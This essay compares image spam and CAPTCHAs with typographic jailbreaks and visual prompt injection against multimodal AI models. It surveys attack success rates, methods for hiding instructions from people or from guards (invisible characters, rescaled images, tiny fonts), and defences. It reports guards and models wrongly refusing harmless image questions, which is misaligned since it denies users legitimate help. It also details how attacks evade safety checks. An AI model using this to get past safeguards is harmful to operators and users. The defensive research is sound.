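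One of Balakrishnan's results doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation, that pictures work because they look unlike typed text to the model. The researchers used two separate embedding models to measure the distance between each prompt and its picture. Attacks succeeded more often when the distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 across the text sizes. Legibility probably accounts for much of this, because a picture with text too small to read is both far from the typed prompt and useless as an attack.

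The training and representation explanations are compatible, since text-only training could be why a model's refusals depend on representations typical of typed text. But they call for different ways to restore refusals. If the model never learned that a request in an image can be harmful, it needs new training examples with images. If it can already recognise the harm but the image shifts its representation of the request, correcting that shift should be enough.

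*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Researchers can represent a model's tendency to refuse as a direction in its space of internal numbers, and pushing the model along that direction makes it refuse more. In this study, safe and unsafe pictures both lay far along the direction, so it didn't separate them. The researchers measured what meaningless coloured images had in common and subtracted it. The direction learned from typed text then worked better on pictures, without any safety examples that contained images. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) takes a similar approach, using matched typed and pictured inputs to estimate the shift that pictures cause and then correcting it.

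These results favour the view that the model keeps its ability to refuse but receives a distorted signal. The findings seem to conflict on the direction of the distortion. *MMAligner* found that unsafe pictures moved away from refusal, while the study that subtracted coloured images found that all pictures lay towards it. The studies may have measured different models or different points in the processing.

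Attaching any picture, even one unrelated to the request, can also change how readily a model refuses. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found this effect even when the researchers told the models to disregard the picture. In Li's tests, a blank image raised refusals of typed harmful requests from 86% to 96% on one small model and lowered them from 79% to 72% on another. In MMJailBench, a blank image raised the success rate by only about two points. A comparison between typed and pictured requests therefore needs a third condition, the typed request with an irrelevant picture attached, to separate the effect of the words in the picture from that of the picture itself.

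## Who must read the text: the three cases compared

In image spam, CAPTCHAs and typographic jailbreaks, someone puts text in a picture so that one reader acts on it while another misses it or lets it through. The cases differ in who those readers are and in how easily an attacker can try again.

| | Image spam | CAPTCHA | Typographic jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the image | The spammer | The website | The user |
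| Who must read it | The recipient | The human visitor | The model |
| Who must fail to read it or to object | The spam filter | The attacker's program | The same model's refusal training, and any separate safety check |
| Attempts the attacker needs | Millions of emails per campaign | About 100 per account at a 1% success rate | One to five in the 2023 experiments |
| Cost of one attempt | Far below a cent | About a ten-thousandth of a cent for a program, a cent for a paid worker | One question to the model |
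| Feedback to the attacker | Sales, and test runs on a free copy of the filter | Pass or fail, at once | The model's whole reply |

A CAPTCHA is meant to stop the attacker's program from reading the picture, so the last three rows describe the person running that program, not the website. A jailbreaker needs little access to the model. Gong and colleagues assume an ordinary user who can send one message, read the reply and at most adjust a setting such as the temperature, which controls how much the replies vary.

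Readers also differ in how much distortion they will put up with. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) points out that people watching a pirated boxing match are on the pirate's side and accept odd cropping. Someone who receives a spam email has no such reason to struggle through distorted text, while someone solving a CAPTCHA to open an account will squint for a few seconds. A model processes whatever picture it receives, so a jailbreaker can distort the text as much as they like, provided the model can still read it.

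### A model with two readers

A simple formula shows how these differences matter. It is a simplification made for this comparison and doesn't come from any of the published studies:

success = gate chance × reader chance

The gate chance is the probability that the gate lets the image through. The reader chance is the probability that the intended reader then reads the text and acts on it.

In the SpamAssassin experiment, a clean picture had no chance of passing when the OCR rule was the only filter. At full distortion, the chance was 100% for random colours and for cuts through the text, and about 34% for crooked letters. With the whole filter running, the chance was between 10% and 25%. Biggio and colleagues kept the text readable but did not measure how many recipients would read it and buy. If one recipient in 10,000 reads a clean advertisement and buys, and distortion halves that rate,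 a campaign of 30 million emails would find 150 to 375 buyers with the whole filter running.

Distorting the text helps a spammer as long as it raises the chance of passing the filter by a larger factor than it lowers the chance that the recipient reads the message. If a clean picture gets through 5% of the time and a distorted one 25%, the spammer gains as long as fewer than four-fifths of the readers give up. The almost illegible fonts that some spammers tried in 2006 were probably past that point.

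A gate can let an image through because it can't read the text or because it reads the text and doesn't object:

gate chance = 1 − (chance that the gate reads the text × chance that it objects to what it reads)

Spammers mostly attacked the gate's reading. A jailbreaker can attack either.

### When the safety check reads less than the model

Many providers put a separate classifier, called a guard, in front of a model to block unsafe requests. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five guards on 100 harmful requests, each in eleven disguises. Six of the disguises were pictures accompanied by harmless typed text. The paper reports that guards limited to typed text blocked none of the pictures, although one of its breakdowns has the block rate of a guard called WildGuard starting at 9%. If a guard lets every picture through, only the model's own refusals can stop the harmful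 requests.

They then had the model transcribe each picture and gave the guard the transcript, which raised the blocking rate to between 67% and 90%. If the model would have answered 40% of these requests, then by the formula the attacker would succeed 4% to 13% of the time instead of 40%. This assumes that the guard doesn't mainly block requests that the model would have refused anyway.

Some guards wrongly blocked many more harmless requests than others in exchange for the gain. With transcripts, LlamaGuard-3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the attacks and 9 points more of the harmless requests, while WildGuard's increases were 84 and 69 points. The harmless requests came from a benchmark for excessive refusals, so the guards would probably block fewer requests from ordinary users. But a guard that blocks too readily becomes much more annoying to use once it can read text in images.

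Checking pictures with ordinary OCR falls between these two cases. Song and colleagues ran the OCR program PaddleOCR on hard-to-read pictures of the kind that weakened refusals. It read 66% of the words correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 89% at the image quality where attacks on Claude worked best. If a request depends on two particular words and errors are independent, PaddleOCR reads both correctly 43% of the time and Claude about 80%. A filter that relied on this OCR would have much the same problem as the spam filters of 2006.

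### When the check reads as well as the model

A check can match the model's reading accuracy in two ways. It can read the picture separately and make its own mistakes, or it can judge the model's transcript, so that both work from the same text. The table compares these two checks with one that sees only typed text. It assumes that a check blocks 90% of the requests it reads, the top of the range in Zhang's experiment, and that the model carries out any request it can read unless the check blocks it.

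| Chance that the model can read the picture | Attacker's success: check sees only typed text | Attacker's success: check reads the picture separately | Attacker's success: check judges the model's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 16% | 2% |
| 55% | 55% | 28% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 22% | 8% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

If r is the chance of reading the text, the three columns are r, r × (1 − 0.9r) and 0.1r. A half-legible picture works best for the attacker against a separate check, because the model will sometimes read it when the check doesn't. If the check shares the transcript, distortion only hurts the attacker.

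When the same model reads a request and decides whether to refuse it, we might expect results like those in the transcript column. Some results from Balakrishnan and colleagues fit this. Heavy blur cut the success rate of their attacks from 18% to 0.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from about 75% to 27% on Mistral Large 3.

In Song's results, attacks worked best on text that was hard but still possible to read, which looks more like the column for a separate reader. This could happen if a model's refusals depend on a less accurate reading of the picture than its answers do. The researchers also measured a delay in detecting harm in such pictures, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

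The remedy they tried also supports this explanation. They told the models to transcribe the picture, judge the transcript, and only then answer. On Qwen3-VL, this cut the attack success rate from about 67% to 4%, with no refusals on 300 harmless document tasks, though the models' output doubled in length.

CAPTCHA-style clutter had much less effect than blur. Random strokes and grids raised the success rate on Qwen3-VL from 8% to 12%, compared with 65% for blur.

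### What better machine reading changes

Better OCR helps a spam filter because it lowers the spammer's chance of getting past the filter and doesn't change how well recipients can read the message. A spammer can respond by distorting the text more, but then fewer recipients can read it.

For a CAPTCHA, the website is the sender, and its success rate is the chance that a program fails times the chance that a person passes. If people pass 90% of the time, the website's success rate against the 2014 solver that read 22% of reCAPTCHA's pictures is 0.78 × 0.9, or 70%. Against Google's network, which read 99.8% of its test pictures, it is 0.2%. Even the 70% is too high, because a program can try again. Harder pictures don't solve the problem, since they also lower the human pass rate.

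In a jailbreak, better reading can raise the reader chance and lower the gate chance at once. The table shows that the net effect depends on the check. If the check covers only typed text, every improvement in the model's reading helps the attacker. If the check reads pictures separately, improvement helps the attacker until the model and the check can both read a little over half of them, and then it helps the defender. Once both can read every picture, the attacker's success depends only on how often the check flags what it reads.

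There is evidence that models are becoming more likely to read the text successfully. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much worse models performed when a request was written as a jailbreak. Complicated ciphers greatly reduced the performance of less capable models, but the loss shrank as capability grew. The study used encoded text rather than pictures, but a model that can decipher more can also carry out more of what it deciphers.

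People can still read some text that machines miss. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) concerns pictures that overlay two legible texts, one in thin outlines and one in shading. Vision-language models read only one of the two. In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025), four people who knew to look for hidden words in social-media-style posts found nearly all of them. Another 114 participants had no warning, and most of their answers were also right, but the models often failed to perceive the words. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes ways of writing text that at least 80% of people recognised and automated moderation rarely flagged. Anyone who wants to get abuse past a platform's moderation and in front of people is therefore still in much the same position as the image spammers.

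### The CAPTCHA turned round

Visual prompt injection can reverse the readers' roles by using text that a model reads and a person overlooks. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) describes a test of the same name in which only a machine can see the message. Graves hid instructions in trivia questions using Unicode characters that take up no visible space. Each instruction asked for a particular wrong answer, so a model that gave that answer had followed the hidden text.

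Although the models could receive the characters, none of the five followed the instructions more than 1.1% of the time without hints or tools. When they could run Python code but got no hint, the rate was between 0% and 11%. With code and an explanation of the encoding, some combinations reached 98% to 100%. An attacker who controls only a web page can't supply that explanation, so, as Graves acknowledges, the high figures mainly measure what the models can do.

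His test used characters, but text in pictures can also go unnoticed by people. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), hidden instructions worked in 303 of 800 queries at the most effective text size and in 214 at a slightly smaller one. Smaller text was less noticeable to people but harder for the model to detect. Spammers faced the reverse trade-off, since they needed people to read the text and filters to miss it. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that show a different pattern when a system rescales them.

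Spammers' filler text was an early version of this idea. It was meant for the filter and, according to *"In vivo" spam filtering*, disappeared or was barely noticeable when the email was displayed. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* describes recent phishing emails that contained innocuous text about sportswear and a love story in a font too small to see, apparently to make an AI filter judge the emails harmless. The researcher who found the emails had not seen the trick work.

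Human review fails in the reversed case because the attacker has designed the picture so that the reviewer can't read the text. The traveller who asks an assistant to compare hotels could look carefully at the lobby photograph and still approve it. If the text appears only after rescaling, the model receives a different picture from the one the traveller sees. A reviewer would need to see the rescaled version or a transcript of what the model read. Human review worked for image spam because an advertisement that nobody could read was worthless, and anyone who opened the spam folder could judge a doubtful email.

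### Where the comparison breaks

Spam filters could also check the sender, however distorted the image was, whereas a guard usually checks only the request. The provider knows which account sent the request, but a new customer's first question comes from an account with no history, unlike mail from a computer that has already been sending spam.

Spammers also needed many messages to get through. If a better filter lowers each message's chance of passing from 25% to 1%, the campaign that found 375 buyers finds 15, and the spammer may give up. A jailbreaker with a 1% chance per attempt needs 100 attempts on average to get one answer, if the attempts are independent. Those attempts might get the account suspended, but otherwise they take little money or effort. A jailbreaker also doesn't have to send millions of near-copies, which a filter could match to a known original.

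Varying the attack helps the jailbreaker too. In Zhang's experiment, the average disguise worked on 17% to 20% of requests against the best guard alone, but at least one of the eleven disguises worked on 66% of requests with one model and 82% with another. Transcribing the pictures did not change this much. With transcription and the strongest guard, at least one disguise still worked on 68% to 70% of requests.

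Much of what remained came from a disguise that leaves the text easy to read. Zhang and colleagues found that guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text, but only 43.4% of the same requests wrapped in program code. Better OCR can't help a guard that already has every character, though it would have been enough against most image spam, because a filter that could read "buy this stock" had little trouble recognising an advertisement.

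The main difference is that the model is both the reader the attacker wants to reach and the one that should refuse. With image spam, the filter was responsible for blocking the message, and only the recipient could buy the shares it advertised. Spam filtering therefore offers no precedent for a reader that understands a request perfectly and must decide whether to carry it out.

Researchers have disagreed about how to classify image spam. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Image Spam Classifiers* (2021) treats it as a target for adversarial perturbations, small calculated changes that make a classifier err. It predicts that spammers would very probably start using them soon, though the researchers knew of none who had. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that image spam was a different kind of attack, because spammers drew their pictures from scratch and didn't need to stay close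 to an existing one. Typographic jailbreaks fit that description better, since the user makes the picture and only has to preserve its message.

Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether an attacker has an easier option. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of designing a subtle sticker. Spammers in 2006 had good reason to use pictures, because filters read typed text well, but a jailbreaker may have no such reason. In Balakrishnan's tests on GPT-4o, typed jailbreaks worked far more often than pictures of the same text.

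## What the two precedents predict for defences of multimodal models

Image spam had almost vanished from email by the middle of 2008, after mail providers combined several kinds of filter, although it's uncertain how much of the decline the filters caused. Text CAPTCHAs went the other way: programs learned to read them, and websites had to switch to other tests. Someone defending a multimodal model could find hope in the first case or a warning in the second. Together they suggest five predictions:

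1. Extracting the text from an image and checking it stops plain text, but works less well as the text gets harder to read.
2. Signs that someone tried to hide text from the check are useful evidence.
3. Several kinds of evidence together work better than one check.
4. Attackers who meet a working check move to another carrier, as spammers moved to PDF files.
5. A defence that relies on a reader's weakness stops working when the reader improves.

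The first four predictions come from image spam and the last from CAPTCHAs. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 bear on all five, but many report only how often attacks succeed, not how often the defence rejects harmless images. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests for these wrongful refusals, reports a significant lack of benchmarks for them.

### Extracting the text and checking it

An OCR check in front of a model closely resembles SpamAssassin's OCR plug-ins. In 2023 Gong and colleagues tried three defences against the FigStep attack: an OCR check, random noise added to the image, and a changed system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). They judged all three ineffective and designed variants of the attack to get past the OCR check.

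Newer checks use a multimodal model to read the image. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a test of visual prompt injection, GPT-5-mini extracted the text from each image. The model under attack then received the user's request, the image and the extracted text. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded on three models.

| Text that accompanied the image | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
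| Extracted text, with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning to ignore instructions found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All extracted text, between two notices that it is untrusted data | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Of the defences in the paper, these checks reduced attack success most consistently. Removing the injected instructions from the extracted text helped least, probably because the model could still read them in the image. A spam filter could withhold the whole email, but this defence still passes the attacker's image to the model.

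Marking the text as untrusted worked better, but it depends on the model following the notice, and short tests can make it look stronger than it is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a similar "sandwich" of notices, using only typed text. Secrets leaked at a rate of 0.4% over 25 rounds of attack and 3.8% over 277.

A stricter method replaces the picture with a text version, so that refusals learned from typed text apply. In *VLSBench* (2024), replacing the pictures in 200 test cases with captions written by GPT-4o clearly raised the refusal rate of two multimodal models. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o with ECSO, a related defence in which the model moderates itself and answers again from text alone. ECSO cut the success rate of an attack that disguises the request from 56.6% to 27.5%, but FigStep's only fell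 from 9.7% to 8.3%. GPT-4o already refused most FigStep requests, and it seems to have answered the rest for reasons unrelated to the picture.

Song and colleagues also tried having the model transcribe the image first, which worked much better, even on hard-to-read pictures, because the check judged the model's own transcript. The first prediction therefore applies to defences that read the image with a separate OCR program, not to those that check the model's transcript. The closest equivalent in spam filtering is the plug-in that merged the frames of an animated GIF.

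Developers can also train the model on pictures. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe examples with images. FigStep's success rate fell from 15.5% to zero, and an attack that splits the request between the picture and the typed text succeeded 1.2% of the time, down from 20.2%. The 15.5% is far below the 84–88% that Gong's group measured on the same family of models, partly because Jia's group counted an answer only if it was harmful, on topic and reasonably detailed. Their tables of defences don't include wrongful-refusal rates, so a model that refused every request with a picture would get a perfect score.

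*SafeCap* (2026) combines training with converting images to text. The model learns to write captions that bring out anything relevant to safety, and is rewarded when a separate language model can reach the right safety decision from the caption. Average safety scores rose by 3.7 to 19.0 points across four model settings, while scores on six tests of visual skill stayed about the same or improved. A model can do well on such tests and still refuse harmless requests that look suspicious.

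Li and colleagues measured that kind of error by showing ten models a picture containing a written harmful request and asking an unrelated, harmless question. On average the models refused 29% of these questions, compared with 2.6% of the same kind of question without a picture. The table gives results for six of the models, including how often each refused when the typed prompt asked it to carry out what the picture described.

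| Model | Harmless question, no picture | Harmless question beside harmful text | Harmful request in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.1% | 59.9% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 54.5% | 97.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 32.1% | 99.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.0% | 19.4% | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.9% | 11.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 10.6% | 100% |

The last row is encouraging. Qwen3.5-9B refused every harmful request in a picture and wrongly refused about one harmless question in ten, while Qwen3-VL-2B did worse on both counts. Wrongful refusals are therefore not simply a result of strictness. Some models seem to react to the mere presence of harmful words, much as a keyword rule does, whereas others take more account of what the user is asking for.

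### Signs of concealment

The Cagliari researchers proposed treating distorted text as a sign of spam. The idea suited email because few legitimate senders put their whole message in an image. Multimodal models, however, routinely receive text in screenshots, photographed receipts, scanned contracts and slides with busy backgrounds. Many of these images are blurred, tilted or badly compressed, so a detector that treats such flaws as signs of an attack will often flag harmless images.

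*BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares detectors that look for injected instructions in full-page screenshots. The published scores imply that half of the screenshots contained an injection and that the detectors caught the shares of these shown in the middle column.

| Detector | Injected screenshots caught | Harmless screenshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, trained for the task | 93% | 6.1% |
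| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 12.5% |

Even the best detector would be a nuisance in a browsing assistant. If it looked at 20 harmless screenshots during one task and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − (1 − 0.0608)²⁰ ≈ 71%

Some detectors also did worse on screenshots than on the pages' text. GPT-5.4 nano's F1, a score out of 100 that drops when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms, fell from 78 on text to 38 on screenshots. Flash-Lite's fell by less than five points.

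*WAInjectBench* (2025) reports a much lower false-positive rate for a prompted GPT-4o detector, which flagged 0.28% of harmless screenshots and none of the harmless images embedded in pages. But the detection rates were only 12–29% when attackers used changes too small for a person to see. JailGuard, a defence designed for images with such changes, caught few of the malicious images and raised the most false alarms.

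*MPIDetector* (2026) instead asks a language model to reason about the intent behind odd-looking marks in an image. It reports that this effectively eliminated false positives in a test with 2,000 attack images and 1,072 harmless ones. However, some of the harmless images came from Yoga-82, a collection of photographs of yoga poses. These photographs are about as easy to tell from injected instructions as Flickr photographs were from stock advertisements.

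*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a harder test, built from 2,092 screenshots of real websites. A language model wrote three pieces of text in a similar style for each of nearly 10,000 pairs of a screenshot and a user's instruction. One diverges from the instruction, one agrees with it and one is neutral. Only the divergent text counts as an attack. Another model then placed the text in the screenshot. Attacks make up 62% of the finished set, so a detector that flagged any inserted text would be right 62% of the time and would flag every harmless example. To do better, a detector has to compare the inserted text with what the user wants.

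Wording can mislead a detector too. *Omni-UBench* (2026) added typed instructions resembling those in known jailbreaks to harmless queries. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 37% of these inputs, and MiMo-V2.5 wrongly flagged 15%. An attacker can also avoid anything that looks strange. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), 72% of typed attacks written in fluent prose succeeded despite a filter that measures how probable the text is.

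A detector that looks for concealed text would miss FigStep's picture, because its text is plain and legible. Detecting distortion can still be useful if it only triggers another step, such as transcribing the image before answering, because a blurred receipt would then delay the answer instead of causing a refusal. SpamAssassin used weak evidence in a similar way, by adding a few points to a message's spam score.

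### Several kinds of evidence

Biggio and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's other rules caught most image spam even when its OCR rule failed. The best comparison for multimodal models is Jia's test of 13 add-on defences on GPT-4o. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded against five of those defences.

| Defence | FigStep | Distracting pictures | Disguised request | Request split between picture and text |
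|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 23.0% | 56.6% | 12.9% |
| AdaShield-S (adds a protective prompt) | 1.3% | 9.1% | 37.9% | 1.4% |
| ECSO (answers again from text alone) | 8.3% | 13.2% | 27.5% | 5.7% |
| CIDER (checks how well picture and text match) | 9.2% | 3.2% | 55.5% | 10.1% |
| QGuard (judges the request) | 2.6% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| MLLM-Protector (judges the answer) | 4.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

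No defence did best on every attack. CIDER stopped most of the attacks with distracting pictures and almost none of the disguised ones, and QGuard did the reverse. If an operator runs both, an attack has to get through each of them, so its success rate can't exceed the lower of its rates against the two alone. On these figures, the pair would hold each of the four attacks to a success rate of 3.2% or less, provided each check blocked the same requests as it did alone.

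*WAInjectBench* gives a similar reason to combine checks. Detectors that read a page's text missed almost all the malicious pop-ups, while GPT-4o caught 75% of them in screenshots.

Many published attack rates describe a single layer of defence. Balakrishnan and colleagues, for example, turned off the provider's guardrails before testing three commercial models. A real service with its guardrails on might resist attacks better than the tested models did.

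Adding layers doesn't always help, though. In the study of fluent typed attacks, a guard model cut the success rate to 3%, while a prompt encouraging the model to refuse left it at 75%, so the guard provided nearly all of the protection. In the study of leaked secrets, a single filter on the model's output prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. Layering several defences that relied on the model's own judgement did not stop all the leaks, although the worst leak was far less severe than with any of them alone. The output filter's task was easy because it knew which secrets to protect, whereas no list of strings could cover every harmful answer.

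The layers also have to fail on different inputs. An attack that makes the model misjudge a request may well also make a guard built from a similar model misjudge it. The mistakes of a blacklist and an OCR program, by contrast, were unrelated.

Wrongful refusals also add up when any layer can block a request by itself. Two checks that each wrongly block 5% of harmless images could together block up to 10%. Spam researchers saw the same problem with Flickr photographs, where letting any one of three filters block a picture caused far more false alarms than requiring two to agree.

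False positives are a serious problem with current guard models. In *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), the best guard model wrongly flagged 43% of 428 harmless image-text pairs, and another flagged 78%. Each pair was chosen because one part looks unsafe by itself. Ordinary users would see fewer errors than on these hard cases, but the pairs include the kind of question a nurse or content moderator might ask.

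A safety prompt also raised refusals of harmless image questions in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), where one Qwen3-VL model refused 43.7% of them in one subject area. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) tested typed requests and found that adding OpenAI's classifier to a model significantly increased refusals of harmless prompts, yet an automated attack still succeeded more than half the time.

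The spam precedent supports layered defences if the layers examine different things and the system adds up their evidence before deciding. Spam filters met these conditions more easily than defences of multimodal models do.

### Moving to another carrier

Pictures of plain text are now in much the same position as picture attachments were when spammers turned to PDFs. On the five commercial models that Jia's group tested, FigStep succeeded 12.5% of the time on average, compared with 25.4% for the attack with distracting pictures and 30.8% for the disguised request. On each model, at least one of these two attacks did better than FigStep.

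The words can also be divided among several images, each harmless by itself. Gong and colleagues did this in a version of FigStep they used on GPT-4V and GPT-4o, so checking images one at a time was already inadequate against the first generation of these attacks.

Images can help an attacker without containing any forbidden words. In MMJailBench, Wang and colleagues attached different images to the same requests. Attacks succeeded 34.8% of the time without an image and 47.7% of the time with an authorisation document that seemed to permit the request. An OCR check would find nothing objectionable in such a document. A defence would have to determine whether the permission was genuine, which spam filters never had to do with the text of an advertisement.

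Audio and video are harder to assess because few evaluations cover them. *Omni-UBench* tested guards by replacing the harmful part of each input with meaningless content. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, used as a guard, still flagged all the text inputs, all the inputs combining text and audio, 99% of those combining text and an image, and half of those combining text and video. On average it flagged 87% of the masked inputs, and MultiGuard, a guard model, flagged 77%. A guard like Qwen2.5-Omni-3B would score well on a test that contained only harmful recordings, although its decisions seem to depend little on what the recordings contain.

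*OmniGuard* (2025) describes a single guard that takes text, images, video and audio in any combination and explains its decision in words. Using one guard leaves no gap between scanners like the one PDF spam exploited. It should help when an attacker splits a request between a recording and a typed question, since one program checks both. The guard would still need to interpret speech as accurately as the model it protects, or an attacker could use recordings that only the model can interpret.

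Many recipients may not have bothered to open PDF spam, but models process any format the operator accepts, so the fourth prediction is more worrying for multimodal models than it was for email. However, the evidence for it comes from researchers, who look for new carriers because new attacks are worth publishing. Someone who only wants an answer from a model may never need a new carrier, since typed jailbreaks still work on many models.

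### Relying on a weak reader

CAPTCHAs protected websites only while programs were bad at reading them. Some multimodal models are accidentally protected in a similar way, because they can't make out a disguised request well enough to answer it. Jia and colleagues scored answers from five openly available models, from 1 to 5, on how closely they matched the request, and the scores show this effect.

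| Model | Plain text in a picture (FigStep) | Disguised request | Match between answer and disguised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 44.5% | 0.3% | 1.19 |
| Kimi-VL | 39.9% | 10.3% | 1.79 |
| GLM-4.1V | 51.3% | 22.7% | 2.66 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30.9% | 34.6% | 3.29 |
| Gemma 3 | 28.3% | 54.7% | 3.62 |

DeepSeek-VL2 answered almost half the plain requests, so it didn't refuse especially often. It was safe from the disguised requests probably because it couldn't interpret them. Gemma 3 refused more of the plain requests but was the easiest of the five models to attack with disguised ones. An operator who replaced DeepSeek-VL2 with Gemma 3 would get better answers but lose this accidental protection.

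A model that can read a disguised request may still refuse it, unlike the OCR programs used to attack CAPTCHAs. This is why commercial models can differ so much in how often they answer such requests. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 7.5% of the disguised requests, GPT-5 answered 15.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50.7%.

Plain text in pictures gives even less protection of this kind. In MMJailBench, the models misunderstood 4.1% of the requests shown in images and 0.4% of the typed ones. A service that blocks forbidden words only in typed text can no longer count on the model to overlook them in pictures.

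*Dyslexify* (2025) describes a defence that deliberately weakens CLIP's ability to read by switching off the components that pass on information about written text. This improved accuracy by up to 22% on photographs with misleading words added, and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary photographs. The altered CLIP should be less likely to mistake an apple for an iPod because of a handwritten note.

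This defence won't stop working as CAPTCHAs did, because attackers could write better programs to read CAPTCHAs but can't improve the reading of a model that someone else runs. However, the owner's model can no longer read text. That may be acceptable in medical imaging, and the paper demonstrates the method on a model for diagnosing skin lesions. The defence would make no sense for an assistant that people use to read receipts and road signs.
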